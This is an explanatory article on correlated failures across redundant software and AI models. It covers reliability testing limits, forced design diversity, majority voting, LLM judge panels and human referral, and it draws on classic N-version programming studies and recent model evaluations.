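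Amazon's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative shows that a system can improve without reducing the number of failures it shares with others. Between 2020 and 2021, its error rate on a set of about 12,000 Chinese restaurant reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points. Baidu's and Google's services had both failed on 36.7% of the reviews that Amazon's had got wrong, but on only 11.6% (78) of the reviews that Amazon's went on to correct. Amazon's service also began to fail on 78 other reviews that both competitors were getting wrong, so the number of systemic failures, where all three services fail, did not change.

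Difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that 8% of inputs are hard and the rest are easy. Each of three services fails on 80% of the hard inputs and 10% of the easy ones, and their failures are independent on any given input. One service then releases an update that fails on 7% of the easy inputs but still on 80% of the hard ones. Whether the update fails on an input doesn't depend on whether the old version did.

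The update lowers the service's error rate from 15.6% to 12.8%. Its two competitors fail together on 27% of the inputs the old version got wrong, but on only 9% of those the update corrects. In a set of 12,000 inputs, the update corrects about 109 systemic failures and creates about 105.

These figures are close to the real ones, but many other combinations would also fit. The record therefore doesn't show that companies neglected the cases their competitors failed on, or that shared training data kept the services from improving on those cases. Mislabelled reviews could also contribute to the shared failures. Whatever the cause, a falling error rate is poor evidence that fewer inputs make every service fail.

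Comparisons between weaker and stronger language models suggest a similar pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also concludes that models' errors become more alike as performance improves. But wrong answer keys could explain part of both results, and neither paper tracks the same product through successive updates, as Toups and colleagues did.

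### Joint failures that tests seldom include

Suppose that two systems process n random test inputs and never fail together. The highest joint failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If two systems have no joint failures on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, their joint failure rate is probably below 0.3%. This limit is no help if each system fails once in 1,000 inputs, because the joint rate then can't be higher than 0.1%.

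Suppose these systems, like the two versions in the earlier example, fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as they would if they failed independently. The table shows how easily a test could miss these shared failures.

| Test inputs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures expected at the actual rate | Chance of seeing none at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
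| **1,000** | 0.001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| **10,000** | 0.01 | 1 | 37% |
| **30,000** | 0.03 | 3 | 5% |

A single joint failure among 30,000 inputs would be good evidence against independence, but testers need about that many inputs to be fairly sure of seeing one. They can run the second system only on the inputs that the first got wrong, but they still have to run the first system on all 30,000 and check its answers.

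Even when joint failures are fairly common, a test can record too few of them to estimate their rate precisely. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 mathematics problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1% for the joint failure rate. Chen calls that benchmark the only one in the study with enough joint failures to estimate their rate at all. The harder benchmark, given to 15 models, produced only 6 joint failures, with an interval of 1.1% to 6.4%.

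A failure too rare to appear in any test can still affect many people. If two systems fail together once in a million inputs and process 100 million inputs a day, they will do so about 100 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

Researchers are developing ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs without waiting for them to occur. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), ordinary sampling would need an infeasible amount of computation to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly moves computing effort towards partly written responses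 that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method uses the model's internal activity to choose these responses, and weights the results so that the extra effort does not inflate the estimate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a test set to rare queries it does not contain. The researchers score how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They acknowledge that the forecast depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set, and that even the ten highest scores may not capture the extremes.

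These methods estimate how often one model does something specific. To estimate how often two models fail together, researchers would need to recognise inputs on which both are close to failing, including in ways nobody has thought to look for.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. The required probability of failure was typically between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years before they could expect one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

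Extrapolating from successive corrections does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the line for Nagel and Skrivan's program to the required reliability and found that developers would have to remove about 17 mistakes. Finding the last one would take an average of 22 billion tests. If the program handled one input a minute in use, testing it a thousand times faster would still take 42 years. For the other five programs in the same experiment, the times ranged from 19 to 66 years.

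Redundancy can make very low failure rates easier to verify if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions vote once a second and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, or about once in 93 million hours. Testers could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and calculate the system's rate. Without the assumption of independence, the same individual rates are compatible with anything from no system failures to about one every 185 hours.

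Showing that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough. The probability of a joint failure enters the calculation directly, without being multiplied by another small number, so tests must show that it is extremely low.

In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would estimate the chance of system failure at three in 10 billion per hour, more than 300 times lower than the actual chance of about one in 10 million.

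A more realistic model of shared failure would help only if testers could measure everything in it. A formula might predict joint failures from individual failure rates, but testers could derive it only from programs that fail often enough to study, and it might not hold for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli therefore think experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence but cannot establish it for highly reliable software.

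The argument concerns what developers can demonstrate in advance. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some complex products have turned out to be very reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Littlewood and Strigini also found that supplementing testing with other evidence, such as the developer's record on similar products, helps, but not nearly enough. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who concludes from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed something close to that before the test.

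Butler and Finelli's argument applies less to systems that fail often. The commercial speech services that Toups and colleagues audited failed together on up to 13% of a dataset, and a few hundred recordings are enough to reveal failures that common. People are most tempted to assume that systems fail independently when joint failures are too rare to count, but nobody can check the assumption in those cases.

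### What sets of hard cases can add

Testers can choose inputs deliberately rather than at random. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes operational testing, which uses inputs as they occur in practice, from debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to cause failures. If testers choose inputs so that one in ten triggers a mistake that normally appears once in 1,000 inputs, the chance that 200 tests all miss it falls from 82% to less than one in a billion.

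This works only if the testers guess correctly where the mistakes are. If they overlook the same special case as the developers, even a large set of difficult tests may leave the mistake in every version. Frankl and colleagues also show that the method that finds the most failures does not always produce the most reliable program, because it may find mistakes that rarely cause failures in use. But they measure a mistake's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A rare mistake that could kill someone may be worth looking for even if correcting it barely changes the overall failure rate.

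A recent medical test set illustrates the value and the limits of this approach. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) collected 32 cases from real patients, mostly in orthopaedics, and gave them to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They included only cases with a feature, such as an easily overlooked second fracture, that experts expected to mislead a system relying on familiar patterns. Doctors graded the answers against what had happened to the patient.

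The best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven systems failed on 11. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, all seven would have failed on about 6, so the lift (actual shared failures divided by expected) is about 1.8. On one X-ray of a hip, every system missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so a patient who asked several of them would often have seen a mistake apparently confirmed.

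These numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases that all seven systems failed runs from 20% to 52%. Six patients also appear twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without, and at least one of them accounts for two of the 11 shared failures. When the same system was given the same patient in both formats, the verdict differed in 16 of 42 pairs. A system that failed a case might therefore have passed if the question had been put differently.

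ClinEdge cannot show how often all seven systems would fail a patient in ordinary use, because experts chose its cases expecting the systems to get them wrong. Suppose that all seven fail on about a third of such cases. If one patient in 100 has a case like this, all seven would fail about one patient in 300 on these cases alone. If only one patient in 10,000 does, the figure would be about one in 30,000. Researchers would need to count such cases among ordinary patients to tell which figure is closer, and the count would still miss kinds of failure that the experts had not anticipated.

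Sharma and colleagues published four of the cases and kept the other 28 private, because a system exposed to the answers may just reproduce them. Publishing a whole set could also lead every developer to correct their systems against the same tests. The systems would then improve on the same cases and could keep any shared mistakes the set had missed.

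## What redundancy and deliberate diversity can still achieve

Testing cannot remove every shared mistake, but developers can try to make the mistakes in two versions differ. They can require separate teams to use different algorithms, programming languages or testing methods, rather than relying on the teams to differ on their own. This approach is called forced diversity, and Airbus used it for the A320's flight-control software.

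### Two methods with different difficulties

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw their programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller gave each development method its own population, and therefore its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the probability that a program built by method A fails on input x, and θB(x) is the same probability for method B. If the teams work separately, both versions fail on a known input x with probability θA(x) · θB(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

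P(both fail) = E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The first term is the rate at which both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The covariance is the average of (θA(x) − E[θA]) · (θB(x) − E[θB]), weighted by how often each input occurs. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

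For example, suppose half of all inputs test a program's geometry and half test its rounding. Each geometry input causes 3% of the programs built by method A to fail, and each rounding input causes 1% to fail. The table shows the results of pairing a method A program with different partners.

| Partner's method | Fails on geometry | Fails on rounding | Partner's failure rate | Both fail | If independent | Lift |
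|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A again** | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 1.25 |
| **B** | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 1.5 |
| **C** | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.75 |
| **D** | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.5 |
| **E** | 1% | 11% | 6% | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.58 |

Method B differs from method A but has the same weakness, so the covariance is positive and pairing a version from each is worse than using two versions built by method A. Method C has the opposite weakness, so the covariance is negative.

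A negative covariance is much harder to achieve when most inputs are easy for every version. If 99% of inputs never caused a failure, a method A version and a method C version would each fail on 2 inputs in 10,000. They would fail together on 3 in a million, 75 times the rate expected under independence. That would still be better than pairing two method A versions, which would fail together on 5 in a million. Forced diversity can therefore be worthwhile even if the versions' failures remain far from independent.

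Salako and Strigini note that the joint failure rate can be zero even though both versions probably contain faults. This requires that, for every input, at least one of the two methods always handles it correctly. In practice, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment "rather a contrived one".

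In the model, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions, because (θA(x) − θB(x))² is never negative. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods is at least as good as using either one twice. Littlewood and Miller extended this result to larger systems that need only one working version. For instance, with five versions and three equally good methods, dividing the versions 2–2–1 is better than 3–1–1.

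### When a weaker partner helps

Methods D and E in the table are both less reliable than A. D is a better partner for a version built with A than a second A version would be, because D never fails on geometry, where A is weakest. E is a worse partner than a second A version, even though its failures are negatively correlated with A's. E fails so often on rounding that it also fails on too many of the few rounding inputs where A fails. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation or lift can therefore be a mistake.

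Two inferior methods can also make the best pair. If one fails on 5% of geometry inputs and never on rounding, and the other does the reverse, they never fail together, even though each has a failure rate of 2.5%, worse than A's 2%.

A manager would need to know a lot about each method to use these results. Littlewood and colleagues note that people seldom know which inputs a method handles badly. Their knowledge usually concerns how often developers make mistakes, not how often those mistakes cause failures in use. A manager who knows how two programming languages differ and how two testing methods differ also can't tell from that which combinations of language and testing method would differ most from each other.

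Adding a weaker version is riskier when the system combines outputs than when one correct version is enough. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) tested weighted combinations of language models' answers. Equal weights worked best for models of similar ability that made different mistakes. In one test on forensic tasks, the two most accurate models differed greatly in ability, and combining them helped only when one model's weight was between a twelfth and a sixth.

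### Majority voting on easy and hard inputs

A majority vote of three versions fails if two or three of them fail. On an input of difficulty θ, exactly two fail with probability 3θ²(1 − θ) and all three fail with probability θ³. Adding these gives

P(vote fails) = 3θ² − 2θ³.

If three versions fail independently on an input, each with probability θ, the failure probability of one version minus that of their majority vote is θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ). This difference is positive when θ is below one half, so voting helps, and negative when θ is above one half, so voting hurts.

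| Difficulty of the input | One version fails | Three-version vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1% | 0.03% |
| **0.1** | 10% | 2.8% |
| **0.3** | 30% | 21.6% |
| **0.5** | 50% | 50% |
| **0.7** | 70% | 78.4% |
| **0.9** | 90% | 97.2% |

Voting nearly eliminates failures on easy inputs, helps less as inputs become harder, and makes failure more likely on inputs where most versions fail. Whether it helps overall depends on how many inputs are that hard. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail, so a vote of three randomly chosen programs was less likely to fail than one randomly chosen program on every input that caused any failures.

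When language models are used as judges, the majority can be wrong much more often. *STRIVE* (2026) compared eleven such judges with human judgments on 30 items. Six were accurate enough to pass the study's threshold, but fewer than half of those six gave the right answer on 15 items. All eleven were wrong on the same five items. More votes from the same population would make a wrong majority more certain on most of those 15 items.

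Using different methods can also make a vote less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues report that this can happen even if the methods are equally reliable. Suppose there are three unusual kinds of input, each making up 1% of use. Method A fails 80% of the time on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. None fails on any other input.

| | One version | Three versions by method A | One version by each method |
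|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote fails** | 1.6% | 1.79% | 1.92% |
| **All versions fail** | 1.6% | 1.02% | 0% |

Mixing the methods ensures that one version always works, which eliminates failures in a system that needs only one correct version. But it also spreads failures over all three kinds of input, and on each kind, two weak versions can outvote the one that works, so a system that votes fails more often. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods for a three-version vote that did not depend on conditions nobody could check in practice.

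### Votes among the 1986 programs

Knight and Leveson also calculated how reliable their 27 programs would be in three-version votes. According to Littlewood and colleagues' review, the votes were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives more exact figures of about 700 failures per million inputs for the average single version and 37 for the average vote, a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

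Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program. Without it, the factor falls to 11.

| Worst programs removed | Failures of one version, per million | Failures of a vote, per million | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | about 700 | 37 | 19 times |
| **1** | 354 | 32 | 11 times |
| **4** | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| **9** | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| **15** | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |

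Some votes were less reliable than the best single versions. Six versions never failed, but any vote that included both version 8 and version 20 would fail at least 323 times in a million, because version 20 failed whenever version 8 did.

Voting among AI-written programs had similar limits. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, it achieved less than half of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. In tests by Ron and colleagues, votes still failed up to 419 times in a million. Redundancy helps protect against one unusually bad version, but it helps less against mistakes that many versions share.

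### Several ordinary versions or one good one

In a 1997 article, Hatton argued that a company that can afford three versions of a system should build them rather than spend the money on improving one. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise the argument in their 2000 paper, a vote among three versions of ordinary quality should fail less often than a single version that received all the effort, even if failures are correlated. Hatton also concluded that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

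The second conclusion holds only if voting improves reliability by a larger factor when the versions are better. The 1986 data broadly support this, because the improvement rose from 19-fold to 92-fold as Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs. However, they found the opposite trend in the NASA experiment, in which the programs ran under six conditions. Voting reduced failures 64-fold and 12-fold in the two conditions where single versions failed most often, but only 2.1-fold in the condition where they failed least often. Littlewood and colleagues' preliminary modelling showed that the trend could go either way.

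They acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In the NASA data, the programs stayed the same and the conditions changed, so the comparison does not show what happens when developers write better programs. In the 1986 data, removing the worst 15 programs left 12, of which only six ever failed, so the 92-fold improvement depends on very few programs. Still, the objection shows that Hatton's rule cannot be assumed to hold. Deciding a particular case requires estimating how much the same money would improve a single version, and neither dataset provides that estimate.

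Diminishing returns from testing support Hatton's position. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and others in which a second version prevented about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Making the first version that much more reliable might have cost more than writing the second, which did not have to perform all of the first's functions. However, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent errors in the requirements.

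A cheaper option is to run the same program twice under slightly different conditions. The review reports that Tandem computers ran two copies of the software without exactly synchronising them, which protected against 82% of software failures. Many of those failures required a particular combination of events that did not occur on both machines. The method is less dependable for calculation errors. When Ammann and Knight reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

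### Pairing AI-written programs with human-written ones

In July 2026, Almeida and colleagues tested an unusual form of forced diversity by pairing programs written by people with programs written by language models. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. To compare pairs fairly, they removed the least reliable programs from each group until the groups' average failure rates matched.

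The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program. If failures were independent and single programs failed once in 10,000 inputs, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often. One task involved number sequences, and the other was to decide whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Task and failure rate of one program | Two human-written | Two AI-written | One of each | If independent |
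|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number sequences, 1 in 10,000** | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| **Divisibility, 1 in 100,000** | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks. On the number-sequence task, their failures were close to independent, and in some groups of programs, both members of a pair failed together less often than independent programs would. On the divisibility task, they still failed together about 250 times as often as independent programs would.

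These large numbers come from groups in which most programs passed every test. A program that fails any of the 5,000 test cases has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000, so the average can be 1 in 100,000 only if at least 95% of the programs had no failures.

The problem is worse for a third task, on the factors of factorials, which had only 99 test cases. At an average failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, Almeida and colleagues report a 2,093-fold improvement for pairs of human-written programs and a 1,206-fold improvement for pairs of AI-written ones. But the human group contained 2,091 perfect programs and the AI group contained 1,205. If the AI group also contained one program that failed a single test, a random pair would fail only if it was that program twice, and the improvement would equal the size of the group, 1,206. Two flawed human-written programs that failed different tests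 would likewise give 2,093. This explanation is an inference from the published counts, but it also reproduces the figures for programs in C, 897 and 384. The apparent advantage of human-written pairs on this task therefore seems to reflect only how many perfect programs each group contained.

The gains were smaller across all the valid programs, before the less reliable ones were removed. Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one reduced failures about 2.3-fold for number sequences, 8-fold for factorials and 15-fold for divisibility. Making the language models' output more random did not change these figures, but it did make pairs of AI-written programs more diverse.

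Almeida and colleagues also warn of an "improvement paradox". When they paired human-written programs with those from smaller models on the number-sequence task, the improvement exceeded 2.9 million. They consider this figure deceptive because the human-written program provided almost all of the pair's reliability. Programs that people write today with AI assistance may differ less from model-written programs than these older human-written ones do.

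### Image classifiers and corrupted photographs

In machine learning, developers can force diversity by training models to produce different outputs. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested whether this protects image classifiers against conditions missing from their training data, such as lines or water drops across a photograph. One standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary photographs to 35% on photographs with lines drawn over them.

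One study combined 14 models of various designs into all 364 possible groups of three. On ordinary photographs, majority voting was less accurate than the group's best model in most groups. Averaging the models' scores worked better than voting because a confident correct model can then outweigh two uncertain wrong ones. On corrupted photographs, the average accuracy of a group's members predicted the benefit of combining them better than either of two measures of diversity did.

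Rosales and colleagues then trained groups of three models with the same design and rewarded them for making different predictions. This did not make the groups more resistant to corruption. Rewarding the accuracy of both the group and each member helped on three of the four types. Changing the design of a single model also made a large difference. The best model they tested still correctly classified 64% of the photographs with lines, so replacing a weak classifier may do more than adding diverse partners.

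### Panels of models from different companies

Mixed panels of language models often beat their average member, but seldom beat the best one by much. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) combined answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude on 100 research tasks. The panel averaged 71.0, compared with 64.8 for GPT, 62.7 for Gemini and 70.5 for Claude. Its lead over Claude was within the margin of error, and each beat the other on 49 tasks. Kohli found that a panel of nine judges was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best judge on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others.

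Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. This calculation describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it gives only a rough idea of how reliable a vote is. Still, methods that gave better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

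Choosing models for their differences can help. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models whose writing on unrelated prompts had the least structure in common. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than other groups of similar ability.

Two 2026 studies report results for hard questions separately, but both define a hard question by how the models performed. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined the votes of 17 models that answer questions about images, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On 7.1% of questions, the best model was wrong but at least one other was right, and voting recovered 31% of the available score. On another 2.5%, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, so voting lost all of the best model's score. The gain was worth about 2.2 percentage points and the loss about 2.0,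 so the vote scored 86.7%, barely ahead of the best model's 86.3%.

Five of the 17 models belonged to one family and could dominate the vote. When Bugaud gave each family a single vote, the panel recovered 26% of the score on the questions where the majority had been wrong. But it became slightly less accurate on the much larger set of easy questions, which cancelled out the gain. A more complicated method, trained to recognise when an answer was likely to be right, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points on three sets of questions.

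*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) compared two pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems. One pair consisted of two Qwen models, and the other combined a Qwen model with Phi-4. The published percentages for the hardest third of the problems imply the following counts.

| Hardest 166 problems | Two Qwen models | Qwen and Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
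| **Both solved** | 23 | 28 |
| **Exactly one solved** | 25 | 27 |
| **Neither solved** | 118 | 111 |

A second model helped on some hard problems in both pairs, but choosing it from another family made little difference. Both models in the mixed pair still failed on two-thirds of these problems. The 25 or 27 extra solutions are useful only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct. This is easier for a program that can be tested or a proof that can be checked than for a medical diagnosis.

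### Voting, acting on either warning, and asking a person

The best way to combine versions depends on which mistakes matter most. A system that has to recognise emergencies can take a majority vote of three versions, act whenever either of two versions raises an alarm, or ask a person to decide when two versions disagree. The table compares these designs, assuming that versions fail independently on any given input.

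| | Emergency that 10% of versions miss | Emergency that 60% of versions miss | Normal input on which 1% of versions raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One version** | 10% missed | 60% missed | 1% false alarms |
| **Majority vote of three** | 2.8% missed | 64.8% missed | 0.03% false alarms |
| **Act if either of two raises an alarm** | 1% missed | 36% missed | 2% false alarms |
| **Ask a person if two disagree** | 1% missed, 18% referred | 36% missed, 48% referred | 0.01% false alarms, 2% referred |

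Acting on either warning gives the best protection against emergencies that are hard to recognise, but it roughly doubles the number of false alarms. This may be acceptable for a reactor that can shut down safely, but would not suit flight controls, where an unnecessary action can itself be dangerous. Voting prevents most false alarms but makes the system slightly more likely to miss the hardest emergencies.

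Referral avoids both problems only if the person decides correctly, which is difficult when emergencies are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an emergency of the easier kind, 100,000 inputs will produce about 18 referrals for real emergencies and almost 2,000 for normal inputs. The person would see about 110 false alarms for every real alarm and might start to dismiss all referrals.

None of the three designs catches a failure that every version shares. If every version misses an emergency, the vote is unanimous, no version raises an alarm, and there is no disagreement to refer. In Kohli's results, where items had more than two possible answers, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items in 1,000. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and different wrong answers on the other 22, so a rule that referred every disagreement to people would have caught only the 22. The majority vote was wrong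 on 28% of items. The rule would have been wrong on 9% of the items it accepted, but it would have left 68% of all items for people to decide.

Giving the versions different information can help where different programming methods do not. For example, an aircraft can estimate its speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues caution that even this does not guarantee independent failures, because the same situations may be hard for the developers who write the software for each instrument's readings.

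Some shared failures occur because none of the versions has the information it needs. Of the five questions that all 15 models failed in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, one concerned an official resolution whose text the models had not been given. Adding another model without that text would probably not have helped. A person could have looked it up, but a system that refers questions to a person only when two models disagree might not have referred this one, because models that failed the same question usually chose the same wrong option.
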